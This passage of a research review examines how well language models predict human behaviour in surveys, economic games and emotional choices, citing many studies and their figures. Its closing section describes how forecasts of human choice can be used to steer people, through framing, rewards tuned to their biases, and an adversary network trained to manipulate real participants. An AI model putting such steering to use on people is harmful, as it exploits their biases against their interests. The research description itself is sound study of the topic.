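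This comparison can be read in the twins' favour, since using them saved the researchers from first running each study on 180 people. (The saving is much smaller for a group average, because the twins' averages were typically about as far from the human ones as the average of ten randomly chosen people would be.) But even with 650 participants to learn from, XGBoost's correlation stayed below 0.29. That suggests the records themselves contain limited information about how people will answer these questions. If so, a more capable language model would have much the same limit.

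The revised Stanford study had more encouraging results. Adding interviews and survey answers to Claude Opus 5.5's prompts closed about half the gap between demographic simulations and real people on seven of eight measures of distortion, including answers that vary too little and exaggerated treatment effects. The richer simulations matched the real person's answers 73% of the time and those of a simulation with no information about anyone 64% of the time. Peng and colleagues had found the reverse. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model fine-tuned on other participants' records and their answers to the same questions, did better still, matching 75.2% of answers.

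Three of the Stanford researchers founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of people, and a fourth owns shares in it. They collected the data before founding the company but revised the paper afterwards. The Stanford results don't necessarily contradict Columbia's, because the tasks were different. Stanford's model did best when it predicted some of a person's General Social Survey answers from their other answers to the same survey and a long interview. Columbia's twins used personality tests and demographics to predict responses to unfamiliar tasks, such as rating story chapters and job advertisements.

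More data of the same kind does not always improve predictions about new situations. In HugAgent, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), correctly predicted 69% of answers about new situations, while people repeated 86% of their own answers. Huxiu reports that the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model, fell from 62% to 59% as the amount of interview material increased.

The remaining distortion in the Stanford study was excess rationality, which the richer records did not reduce. Participants played five economic games for real money, and adding an interview and survey did not make their choices easier to predict. The average error was 0.29 of the scale with both, 0.27 with demographics alone, and 0.28 when the average choice was predicted for everyone. Participants were fairly consistent when they played again, with an average gap of 0.21 between their first and second choices,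 so more accurate predictions were possible. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's values without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. One remedy they propose is to add records of observed behaviour, such as a person's everyday computer use.

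## Predicting people in bargaining and strategic games

In the economic games that the Stanford simulations predicted poorly, and in salary negotiations, each person's best move depends on what someone else will do. A language model can play by choosing its own offers, or it can forecast what the other person will do. Most tests concern how models play. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, notes that existing game benchmarks rank models by ability and do not compare groups of interacting models with human data.

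### Playing well without predicting people

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum, say $10, and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who turns down $2 gives up $2 to stop the proposer from getting $8. In a single game between strangers, the responder can't recover the money later through a reputation for toughness.

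A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people often reject low ones. In the human experiments that Bin Tareaf uses for comparison, proposers offer 40% of the money on average, and responders reject 16% of offers. These rejections are not necessarily irrational, because a responder who values fairness or is angry with the proposer may give up money and still have coherent preferences.

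This invented example shows what a good forecast is worth to a proposer with $10 to divide:

| Offer | $1 | $2 | $3 | $4 | $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responders who accept | 10% | 30% | 60% | 85% | 98% |
| Proposer's average earnings | $0.90 | $2.40 | $4.20 | $5.10 | $4.90 |

A proposer who expects people to accept any money will offer $1 and earn 90 cents on average, while one who knows the acceptance rates will offer $4 and earn $5.10. But a proposer who always offers half earns $4.90 without forecasting anything, so earnings alone would barely distinguish that proposer from a perfect forecaster.

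A model can also be too good at a game to stand in for people. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 411 people with four models, including GPT 5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (both 2025), at rock-paper-scissors. Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 simple programs with habits a player could learn and exploit. One habit was to play whatever would have beaten the opponent's previous move.

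The strongest models won more often than people did, and against more complicated programs. The researchers then used AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites code to improve its score, to find short programs that predicted each player's moves. The program that best described Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a more detailed record of its opponent's habits than the one that best described people. Using Gemini's moves to forecast people's would therefore overestimate how well people exploit patterns. The wins also aren't evidence that the models can predict people, because the opponents were programs.

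### Which offers people reject

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* reports an early test of whether language models can predict when people reject offers in the ultimatum game. The researchers described a $10 game between two named people, such as Mr. Wagner and Ms. Huang, and had GPT models complete a sentence about whether the responder accepted. They did this for 10,000 pairs of names and every whole-dollar offer. With text-davinci-002 (2022), simulated responders almost always accepted half or more and rarely accepted $0 or $1, and their acceptance rates for offers in between were close to those in human studies. The smaller models accepted fair and unfair offers at about the same rate.

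The averages combine very different results for men and women. Simulated men accepted $2 from a woman 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted $2 from a man 20% of the time. Human experiments have also found sex differences, but not consistently. Text-davinci-002 may have learned the acceptance rates from published studies, because the researchers used the standard form of the game, though they wrote new versions of the other experiments they simulated.

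In August 2026, Bin Tareaf tested for this kind of memorisation by changing the payoffs. Twelve small open models played as responders with 100 points at stake. In one version, a responder who rejected an offer got 40 points instead of nothing, so a responder interested only in points should have rejected everything below 40. A model that had memorised the usual human pattern would have rejected only offers below about a third of the total. Offers between 30 and 40 therefore distinguish the two explanations.

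Only one model, a small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, had the right threshold. It rejected offers of up to 37 points more than 95% of the time and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen3-32B rejected offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which gave it 7 and 3 points less than rejecting would have. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points when it would have received 40 by rejecting.

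These results suggest that models can produce human-looking acceptance rates from memory. But no people played the altered version, so the test counts the most profitable answer as correct, and people might well reject 45 points out of 100 as unfair. The test is also weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026, because Bin Tareaf chose models that could run on one consumer graphics card.

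### Asking for 11 to 20 shekels

Researchers can reduce the risk of memorisation by choosing a less famous game, such as the 11–20 money request game (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012). Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20. Both receive what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels.

The request shows how many steps ahead a player has reasoned. The obvious request is 20. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19, which takes one step of reasoning. A player who expects 19 should ask for 18, and one who expects 18 should ask for 17.

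No single request is an equilibrium, because the other player could always do better by undercutting it. In equilibrium, players vary their requests so that each amount they use pays the same on average. Asking for 20 always pays 20. Asking for 19 pays 19 plus 20 times the chance that the other player asks for 20, so the two pay the same when that chance is 5%. Repeating the calculation for each lower number gives the equilibrium column below. The next column shows what 108 economics students in Tel Aviv requested, and the last shows what each request would have earned on average against them.

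| Request | Equilibrium | Students | Average earnings against the students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 6% | 20.0 |
| 19 | 10% | 12% | 20.2 |
| 18 | 15% | 30% | 20.4 |
| 17 | 20% | 32% | 23.0 |
| 16 | 25% | 6% | 22.4 |
| 15 | 25% | 1% | 16.2 |
| 11–14 | 0% | 13% | 11.0 to 14.2 |

Three-quarters of the students asked for 17, 18 or 19, and almost all of them explained their choice by steps of this kind. Students who asked for less than 17 often described their answer as a guess. A player who correctly predicted the students' choices would have asked for 17 and earned 23 shekels on average, 3 more than the guaranteed payoff from asking for 20.

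In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024), Gao, Burtch and colleagues gave the game to eight models in early 2024, 1,000 times each. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far the distribution of each model's requests was from the students'. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap. For comparison, the last two rows of the table show simple forecasts calculated from the students' percentages.

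| Source of the requests | Requests | Distance from the students |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Almost always 20 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4 | Always 19 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Almost always 19 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 70B | Mostly 19 or 20 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 | Widely spread, with an average of 15.5 | 0.42 |
| Equilibrium | As above | 0.17 |
| Pure guesswork | 10% for each number | 0.14 |

The other three models, all smaller versions of Llama, had distances of 0.39 to 0.50. So all eight were further from the students' choices than a uniform guess, which gives every number the same chance. Centaur, despite being trained on millions of human choices, had a distance of 0.20, which is also worse than a uniform guess.

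Some models got the rules wrong. Claude 3 Sonnet's explanations, for example, sometimes described the bonus as going to the player who requested one shekel more. The models' answers also depended on things that should not matter. GPT-4's answer was 19 in English but nearly always 20 in Chinese. When the researchers ran the English version again in October 2024, Claude 3 Sonnet's answer had changed from 20 to 19.

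Telling GPT-4 to answer as a human player made no difference, and neither did giving the models the demographic details of 143 Americans who had played the game. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the students' own choices reduced the distance to 0.015, but this shows only that the model could copy those choices. Memorization may also explain why models had looked more human in older games. The models correctly recited the rules of the beauty-contest game at least 75% of the time when asked, but almost never those of the 11–20 game.

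Gao and colleagues had the models play rather than predict what people would do, but newer models can get closer to the students' requests even when they play. Bin Tareaf measured how far, on average, a model's requests would have to move to match the students'. Within the Qwen3 family (2025), the distance fell from 5.7 shekels for the smallest model to 0.6 for the largest, Qwen3-32B. Predicting that everyone asks for 17 would give a distance of 1.3, and Qwen3-32B was the only one of the eleven models with results that did better.

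### Putting a theory of play into the prompt

In the 11–20 game, people's answers vary largely because they reason to different depths. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) gave GPT-4o (2024) prompts for players who reason to different depths, then chose the mixture of players whose answers best matched those of the students in Tel Aviv.

Manning and Horton needed to avoid prompts that fit one game but fail in others. If people dividing $20 mostly give away $6 to $9, the prompt "you randomly offer between $6 and $9" will match them closely, but it can't be followed when there is only $5 to divide. The prompt "you are self-interested but fair" can apply to both amounts. To check whether their mixture of prompts carried over to other games, they tested it on variants of the 11–20 game. Simulated players based on historical figures or Myers–Briggs personality types sometimes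 matched people in one variant but not in the others.

For the main test, the researchers generated 883,320 new games by varying the rules, such as the range of numbers and the size of the bonus. They drew 1,500 of these at random and had 4,500 people play one each. They had built the simulated players months earlier, so neither they nor GPT-4o could have adjusted to the results.

On average, the mixture gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as ordinary GPT-4o did. If GPT-4o gave someone's choice a 10% chance, the mixture would typically give it about 15%. The mixture gave those choices 1.38 times as much probability as the equilibrium, and 1.48 times as much as a standard theory in which players assume that others reason less deeply than they do. This is some of the best evidence that a language model can forecast strategic choices in games that nobody has played before.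 The evidence covers only people's first move, and the new games were all related to the game that supplied the human data.

*Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (Kong, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tested four newer models, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 4.0 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on two games in which players must work out what others know or will do. One game was about buying a product of uncertain quality, and the other was about crowdfunding. In both games, the models matched people only when the prompt explained the experiment's design and also guided the model's reasoning. For a simple question about demand for a product, explaining the design was enough.

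In both studies, the researchers put some of the knowledge about people into the prompt. To write such a prompt, a negotiator would already need a good theory of how the other side thinks.

### Learning to predict people from simulated players

In *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?*, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2026) used language models to generate data to train a separate forecasting program. They studied a persuasion game in which a travel agent sees seven scored reviews of a hotel and shows a traveller one of them without its score. The traveller then decides whether to go. The agent gains a point whenever the traveller goes. The traveller gains a point for going to a good hotel (average score of at least 8 out of 10) or for skipping a bad one.

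The human data came from a mobile app in 2022, where 210 people made 71,579 decisions in ten-round games against six computer-controlled agents with different strategies. For example, a greedy agent always showed a hotel's best review, while an honest one showed the best review if the hotel was good and the worst if it was bad.

Five language models played thousands of games as travellers. The researchers gave the models brief personas, such as an optimist or someone who cares about location, to vary their choices. They then trained a small neural network on the simulated games and used it to predict the decisions of 100 real people.

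| What the network learned from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 4,096 players simulated by Qwen-2-72B (2024) | 79.1% |
| 110 people | Just under 78% |
| Simulated travellers who consider only the current review | 76.6% |
| 4,110 players simulated by Chat-Bison (2023), approximately | 76.0% |
| 4,096 players simulated by Llama-3-8B (2024) | 71.9% |

It took a few hundred of Qwen's simulated players to train a network that predicted people slightly better than one trained on 110 real people. Only Qwen's players were good enough for this. Those from Chat-Bison and both Llama models gave worse predictions than the simple travellers who considered only the current review.

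That comparison indicates why Qwen did well. The more a model's decisions depended on earlier rounds in the way people's did, the better its games worked as training data. For example, a person whom the agent has tricked into choosing a bad hotel may distrust the next glowing review, and a forecast based on that review alone will miss this. In a further test, limiting a model's memory to one or two rounds made its games less useful. The exception was the honest agent, for which the simple travellers gave the best predictions. Once travellers trust such an agent, they only have to judge whether the review is good.

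The network trained only on simulated games also gave probabilities that matched the outcomes less closely than those from the network trained on people. If a seller relies on a predicted 90% chance of success when the real chance is 75%, for example, sales will fail two and a half times as often as expected.

A small amount of human data improved the predictions. Llama-3-8B had produced the worst training games of the five models, but after it was fine-tuned on data from the 110 people, the network trained on its games reached 80.1% accuracy. Adding the human games to the network's training data left accuracy unchanged but cut the calibration error, the typical gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, from 0.15 to 0.08.

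All of these figures are for new people facing familiar agents, because the same six strategies appeared in training and testing. The game still resembles the problem a real persuader faces. The greedy strategy earned the agent the most against both people and simulated travellers, so an agent who had tested the six strategies only on simulations would have picked the one that earned the most against people.

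### Cooperation and party loyalty in groups

*Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (Moon, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can predict how Americans treat members of the other party. In the dictator game, one player divides money and the other has no say. In the trust game, one player sends money to another, the amount triples, and the receiver decides how much to return. People give and send more to members of their own party.

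The researchers used base models because they think chatbot training replaces many human voices with one helpful one. Each simulated participant had either a list of traits or a long life story that a base model had written in answer to interview questions. For comparison, four human studies each provided one figure for Democrats and one for Republicans. On average, people gave 1.48 more to their own party. The table shows the average difference between the simulated and human figures, calculated from the published results.

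| Model | List of traits | Long life story |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small 24B (2025) | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Mixtral 8x22B (2024) | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (2024) | 0.64 | 0.18 |

The life stories clearly helped, but so did telling the model the year of the original study and filtering out implausible answers. Without these two steps, Mistral's simulated Republicans in one dictator game gave the same amount to both parties, whereas real Republicans gave their own party 0.65 more. Moon and colleagues conclude that the year, the wording of the instructions and the choice of participants can help explain why human studies of the same effect disagree. If so, a forecaster needs to know those details too. The human studies date from 2015 to 2021, so the models may also have been trained on text about them.

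Those games consist of single decisions. Bin Tareaf's twelve models also played ten-round games, and in these they behaved much less like people. In the public goods game, four players each get 20 points per round and choose how much to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone. People typically contribute about half at first, then less and less as they see others holding back. Eight of the eleven models with complete results started close to the human level, but none was close to it at the end. Seven contributed more at the end than at the start. A simple rule from 2001, in which players contribute if others do, reproduced the human decline much better than all but one of the models.

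When players can pay to punish those who contribute little, people contribute more, but the models' final contributions fell in four of the nine cases where a comparison was possible. This error would matter to anyone using the models to design rules for a real group.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. People cooperate in 20% to 50% of rounds. No model's cooperation rate fell within that range, and most models cooperated more than 80% of the time. Swapping the order of the two moves in the prompt lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Order also mattered for the facts in a survey profile.

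### Negotiation in free text

In all of these games, a person responds by choosing a number or one of a few moves. In a real negotiation, people also make counter-offers, bluff, give reasons and walk away. The persuasion game comes closest to this because the agent's message is ordinary text, but the traveller cannot answer it. In preliminary results, Shapira and colleagues also found simulated players useful for predicting people in a game between a buyer and a seller, where a language model plays the seller.

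A model may get good prices or close many deals without being able to predict the other side, because a sensible fixed approach may do well against most people, as with the proposer who always offers half. A direct test would stop real negotiations partway through and have the model predict the person's next offer or the chance that they will walk away.

Such a test would need a simple baseline, like predicting that the person will concede as much as they did last time. It would also need negotiations the model had not seen and people bargaining over their own money. Shapira and colleagues' results suggest that the test should also give the model the whole conversation, because a person who has caught the other side in a lie may respond differently to the same offer.

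## Choices driven by emotion

People who reject a low offer in the ultimatum game often do so out of anger, and they lose the money they were offered. To predict choices like this, a forecaster has to know what causes the anger.

Some feelings are about the options themselves, such as anger at an unfair offer or dread of losing a bet. A forecaster can often infer these from a description of the choice. Other feelings carry over from something unrelated. Someone who has just had an argument may take a bigger risk with their savings, and a forecaster could not infer why from a description of the investment. Bodily states such as hunger, pain and craving make a person temporarily value one thing, such as food or a cigarette, much more. To predict their effect, the forecaster needs to know the person's state when they choose.

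Acting on a feeling can be rational. Food is worth more to a hungry person, who may sensibly pay extra for a sandwich. But it is a mistake to buy a week's groceries as if the hunger will last all week.

### Why calm people mispredict heated choices

The economist George Loewenstein found that calm people underestimate how strongly hunger, craving or anger will affect their own choices. They make the same mistake about other people and about their own past, because the memory of a craving has little of the craving's force. A simple formula describes the error:

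predicted value = (1 − a) × value when heated + a × value when calm

The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight people give to their present, calm valuation when they predict how much they will value something later. Suppose a dieter values a slice of cake at 3 when calm and at 9 during a craving, and always values keeping to the diet at 5. If a is 0.7, the dieter predicts that the cake will be worth 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.8, which is less than 5, and expects to resist it. When the craving comes, the cake is worth 9 and the dieter eats it.

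Language models might also underestimate how strong a craving or a panic is, because people seldom write while they are in the middle of one. They describe it afterwards, and if they understate its strength, a model trained on their accounts could learn to do the same. This is only a hypothesis, and there are reasons to doubt it. Some people do post angry messages or write about a market crash while it is happening, and novelists may exaggerate strong feelings. The training text probably also includes research on how people underestimate such feelings, which could help a model correct for the error.

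### The Iowa gambling task

Psychologists often use the 1994 Iowa gambling task to study how people learn from wins and losses. Players repeatedly take cards from four decks without knowing the odds. Each card wins $100 in decks A and B and $50 in C and D, but some cards also carry a penalty. In the original version, the penalties on ten cards total $1,250 for A or B and $250 for C or D. Ten cards from a bad deck (A or B) therefore lose $250 overall, and ten from a good deck (C or D) gain $250. Penalties are frequent in A and C, and rare but larger in B and D.

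The task's inventors proposed that bodily signals of unease steer people away from the bad decks. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites later research that casts doubt on this. The signals may follow conscious knowledge of which decks are bad rather than produce it, and intelligence often predicted performance better than emotional intelligence did. A model that plays differently from people may therefore differ in memory or reasoning as much as in anything like emotion.

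*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave an 80-round version to 120 people in China, mostly about 19 years old, and had five models play it 120 times each. It changed the payoffs and replaced the decks with treasure chests so that the models could not rely on remembered descriptions of the task. The table shows choices in the last ten rounds.

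| Player | Good deck with frequent penalties (C) | Good deck with rare penalties (D) | Both good decks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32% | 29% | 62% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 27% | 44% | 71% |
| o4-mini (2025) | 80% | 15% | 96% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 40% | 57% | 97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 9% | 88% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 58% | 39% | 97% |

All five models scored significantly better than people over the whole game, and all except GPT-4o came close to the scores of two standard strategies. To compare how players learned, Li and colleagues fitted a formula in which each player keeps a running score for every deck. In each round, the player shrinks every score to A times its previous value and adds the value of the latest card to the chosen deck's score. As in prospect theory, a win of x has a value of x^α and a loss of x has a value of −λ × x^α.

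People's average A was 0.71, so a result kept about 3% of its weight ten rounds later. DeepSeek-R1's A was 0.98, which leaves 80%. The paper describes people as weighing recent and past results more evenly than the models, but its formula implies that people forget faster. This difference is to be expected, because the prompt listed every earlier choice and result, so the models did not have to remember them.

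People were also less sensitive to the size of a loss. Their average α was 0.32, compared with 0.94 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The next table shows this effect by applying each player's average α and λ to ten cards from decks B and D in the original game, with one penalty in each deck.

| Value of ten cards | Deck B (loses $250) | Deck D (gains $250) |
|---|---|---|
| People | +29 | +25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −189 | +184 |

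With the human averages, the losing deck looks slightly better because its one net loss of $1,150 counts only 2.4 times as much as a $100 win. These averages may not describe any real person, but they show how someone could keep choosing a deck that costs them money.

In a separate test, the same five models and another 120 people bet on which of two types of box hid a coin, this time knowing the odds. People made small bets when the odds were close to even and larger ones as the odds improved. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini bet about 90% of their points whatever the odds, which is close to the strategy with the highest expected score.

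The models played the game themselves rather than predicting how people would play. The results show that their play is a poor substitute for a forecast, because it would overestimate how well people learn to avoid a bad deal. Changing the prompt did not help much. GPT-4o's choices followed the same general pattern in 19 variations, some of which told it to play as a child, an older person or someone who likes risk.

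### Anger at an unfair split

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) studied a feeling that the choice itself provokes. It compared 1,017 people with GPT-3.5 (2024) and three 2025 models, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered once as each person, using a profile that included the person's age, gender and scores on five psychological tests.

In each of 60 rounds, an observer saw one player divide 30 points with another, in splits from 15–15 to 20–10. The observer had 10 points and could wipe out the divider's earnings at a price of 0 to 9 points. Before deciding, the observer rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt, from −100 to 100.

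People punished more when the split was less fair and punished less when punishing cost more. The models tended to accept an even split and punish almost any uneven one, including 16–14. The cost of punishing affected them less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 punished more as the cost rose.

The feelings reported by DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini were also more closely tied to their choices than people's were. For unfair splits, after controlling for the price of punishing, the correlation between pleasant feelings and punishing was −0.19 for people, −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.73 for o3-mini. Feelings thus accounted for about 4% of the variation in people's punishing but over half of the variation in o3-mini's (the squared correlations). An observer who feels bad about a split may still decide that punishing is too expensive or none of their business, but o3-mini rarely simulated such observers.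 GPT-3.5's correlation of −0.10 was closer to the human figure, but it responded to price in the opposite direction from people, which made it a worse match overall.

Asking people and models to report feelings made both punish more. The researchers take this as evidence that something like emotion guides the models' choices. For people, they ruled out the effect of filling in a scale by having another group answer a maths problem on the same scale. But a question about feelings may prompt a model to treat the task as a moral one.

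A point was worth 0.01 yuan, so even the most expensive punishment cost little more than one US cent. The models were less sensitive to price than people who had almost nothing to lose.

### Moods from a recalled event

The digital-twin research by Peng and colleagues (2025) included an experiment on moods with 1,000 people and their GPT-4.1 twins. Each person wrote about an event for two minutes. Some recalled a time when they felt grateful for someone's help, while a comparison group described their morning routine. Others recalled a situation they could not control, and their comparison group recalled one they could. The twins were given the same exercises, but the events in their responses were made up because a record of survey answers contains no such memories.

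The participants then rated their feelings from 1 to 7. They also answered related questions, including some about optimism about humanity after the gratitude exercise and mental fatigue after the exercise about control.

| Average rating, comparison group → emotional memory | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 5.19 → 6.00 | 4.34 → 5.67 |
| Lack of control | 2.81 → 3.12 | 2.79 → 3.79 |
| Related questions after the gratitude exercise | 4.82 → 5.21 | 4.39 → 4.90 |
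| Related questions after the control exercise | 3.83 → 4.05 | 3.92 → 4.38 |

The twins' ratings of gratitude and lack of control changed in the same direction as people's, but by 1.6 times as much for gratitude and about 3 times as much for lack of control. Measured in standard deviations, the changes were about 2.5 and 4.5 times the human ones, because the twins' ratings also varied less than people's. The effects on the related questions were closer to the human ones, and for gratitude the remaining difference could be due to chance.

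Twins do not generally exaggerate when told to imagine something. Another study in the same project tested this by asking people and twins to imagine themselves in various situations, and the twins reacted less than people did. This result counts against one possible explanation for the exaggeration, that twins follow instructions more obediently than people, who may write a few words and move on.

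The twins were better at predicting who would feel a lack of control. When they had a person's full record, their ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with people's, compared with 0.11 when they had only demographic facts. The average correlation across all the studies was about 0.2. The full record included long personality questionnaires, which may show who generally feels in control of life.

People can forecast some of these effects quite well. The researchers told 68 academics, managers and students the average gratitude rating of the people who described their morning routine, and asked them to predict the average after the gratitude exercise. In this experiment and four others, the real effect fell within the margin of error of the average forecast.

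This experiment measured feelings and attitudes, not choices. Someone who feels more grateful for a few minutes might leave a larger tip or do nothing differently, and the ratings don't show which.

### Moods during a gamble

To test whether moods change choices, Ho and colleagues had models play the Iowa gambling task. They followed a 2008 human study, in which happy players improved sharply early in the game and sad players improved more gradually. Each model first wrote a short scene meant to provoke happiness, sadness, anger or anxiety, without naming the emotion. The scene stayed in its prompt while it played.

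The main tests used four small open models (gpt-oss-20b, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B). On average, the scenes had no reliable effect on their choices. Anger affected choices in some versions, but not consistently. In one setup, it made Qwen2.5-7B settle on a single deck about 11 rounds earlier and gpt-oss-20b settle later. In another, it made gpt-oss-20b slower to change decks after a bad start.

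The lack of an average effect is weak evidence that there is none. With 18 games per condition, the comparison would usually miss any effect smaller than about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and an effect of that size is fairly large by the standards of psychology. The results still show that giving these models a mood does not reliably make them play like people in the same mood.

### Telling a model to be afraid

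The effects are much larger when the prompt names the emotion. Tak and colleagues tested several models with such prompts in January 2026, and studied Qwen3-4B most closely. They compared the results with published human experiments, in which fear tends to make people avoid risks and anger tends to make them take more.

Qwen3-4B almost never gambled when told to be even mildly afraid, however good the odds. It gambled more when told to be angry, including on bets with a lower expected value than the sure amount. Fear and anger shift people's choices in the same directions, but the model's shifts are far too large to use as forecasts, because frightened people still take some bets.

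The model's reasoning suggests that this happened because it tended to work out what a frightened person should do and then do it, treating fear as another instruction. Tak and colleagues compare this with applying a theory of emotion, which may include the rule that fear leads to caution but not how much caution.

Researchers also tried changing the numbers a language model uses internally to represent its input, since some patterns in those numbers correspond to emotions. Adding the pattern for fear made Qwen3-4B more cautious by degrees, and it still gambled more often when the odds were better. This is more like human fear, although the effects were smaller and less reliable. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which users of most commercial models do not have.

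Other emotions produced a mixture of matches and failures:

- People who are sad tend to mind unknown odds less. Telling the model to be sad made it mind them slightly more, while adding the internal pattern for sadness had the human effect.
- Anger made the model recommend harsher punishment in legal cases, as it does with people.
- Angry people give less to welfare recipients and sad people give more. The prompts had no clear effect on the model's allocations, and the internal patterns for both emotions increased them.

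### Forecasting reactions to someone else's anger

In the 2024 study by Lippert and colleagues, GPT-4 did much better at forecasting how people judge someone who shows emotion. In 27 versions of an experiment, 7,665 people from 23 countries saw or read about a man or woman who responded to an incident at work with or without anger. They then rated the person on six traits: competence, warmth, dominance, assertiveness, status and being out of control. Treating male and female participants separately gave 24 effects of anger to predict.

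The results were unpublished, so GPT-4 (June 2023) could not have memorised them. The average of its 50 forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for the average forecast of 119 researchers. The correlation for GPT-3.5 (2023) was 0.07. GPT-4 predicted the size of the effects nearly as well as the researchers did, with a mean squared error of 0.03 compared with their 0.02.

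The high correlations are less impressive than they look, because gender made little difference and most of the variation was between the six traits. A forecaster who knew, for instance, that anger makes someone seem less warm and more out of control could get much of the pattern right. The averaged forecasts of two groups of volunteers from a New Zealand university, who had no expert training or help, had correlations of 0.84 and 0.92. But their errors were 0.13 and 0.17, so GPT-4 was much better at predicting how large the effects would be.

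The study's participants were also observers, presumably calm, giving their opinion of a stranger, so nobody had to predict what a person would do while angry. Such opinions are common in text, and people write them in much the same state of mind as they answer a survey. A model could predict these opinions very well and still fail to predict whether the angry colleague will resign.

### Forecasting choices made in a heated state

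A written scene or a two-minute memory seldom produces strong feeling. The experiments on moods, fear and punishment therefore show that models exaggerate or misplace the effects of mild emotions, but they do not test the gap Loewenstein described between choices made calmly and choices made under strong emotion. They also do not cover regret, panic selling or impulse buying. Models did choose premium products when prompts included treats or other cues of pleasure, which is closer to impulse buying, but a written cue is different from the temptation a real shopper feels.

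A direct test would need choices from people who were really in the state in question. Researchers could, for example, offer office workers a healthy or an unhealthy snack before and after lunch, and have a model forecast both sets of choices. The figures in this example are invented:

| Share choosing the unhealthy snack | After lunch | Before lunch |
|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 70% |
| Model that makes calm people's mistake | 30% | 45% |
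| Model that overreacts to the word "hungry" | 30% | 95% |

Both models correctly predict the direction of hunger's effect on choices, and both are accurate for people who have eaten. They err only for hungry people, where one model underestimates the effect and the other overestimates it.

Researchers should also test models with prompts that don't say how the person feels, because a shop or broker rarely knows this about a customer. The model would then have to infer hunger from the time of day, or panic from a customer's messages and a falling market. A model may be of little use if it predicts frightened investors' choices well only when told that they are frightened.

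## Using a model of human choice to steer decisions

Someone who can predict how people will respond to each available wording, price or layout can influence them by picking the option that gets the desired response. For example, a broker who can predict the reactions of frightened investors to different messages can use those predictions to choose which message to send.

### From a forecast to influence

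Suppose the organiser of the low-odds gamble from the beginning wants players to choose the $30 option. Under the plain wording 42% of people chose it, and under the two-stage wording 74% did. An organiser who could forecast those figures would use the two-stage wording and gain 32 players in every hundred without changing the prizes or probabilities. If people's choices did not depend on the wording, the organiser would have to offer a better prize.

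Someone who sets the rewards can also exploit a known bias. *Reward-Based Deception with Cognitive Bias* (2019) gives an example of a person who follows prospect theory and chooses between two actions. The expected rewards are 2.3 and 2.5, but to this person they seem worth 2.07 and 1.86, so the person picks the action with the lower expected reward. Anyone who knows the person's value and weighting functions can do the same calculation in advance and set the rewards to steer the choice.

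The argument depends on three premises. The forecasts must be accurate enough to show which option works best. The forecaster must control some of what the person sees, unlike a pollster who only predicts an election. The forecaster must also see how people respond and have more than one attempt, in order to correct a bad forecast and try something else.

### An adversary trained on an imitation of people

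Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) demonstrate the argument most clearly in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They first trained a neural network to imitate people's choices in a simple task, using records of ordinary play. They then trained a second network, the adversary, to control part of the task so that the imitator would behave as the researchers wanted. Finally, they tested the adversary on real people.

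The imitator was a small network built for one task, with at most 10 memory cells, rather than a language model. The researchers needed it because the adversary learned by trial and error over hundreds of thousands of training steps, more rounds than people could have played.

| Task | What the adversary controlled | Comparison | Result with the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares (157 people) | When each square paid out | 50% if people chose evenly | 70% chose the target square |
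| Pressing a key or holding back (139 people) | The order of the shapes | 9.5 errors with a random order | 11.7 errors |
| Trust game (209 people) | How much to repay | Random repayments | Significantly higher earnings for the adversary |

In the first task, people repeatedly chose one of two squares and earned a cent whenever their choice paid out. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 payouts to each square, so it couldn't make the target square pay out more often. Instead, it assigned payouts to the target when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's payouts when the person was unlikely to choose that one. Some people tried the other square once, got nothing and went back to the target. The adversary assigned the other square a payout on the very next choice, when these people had already returned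 to the target.

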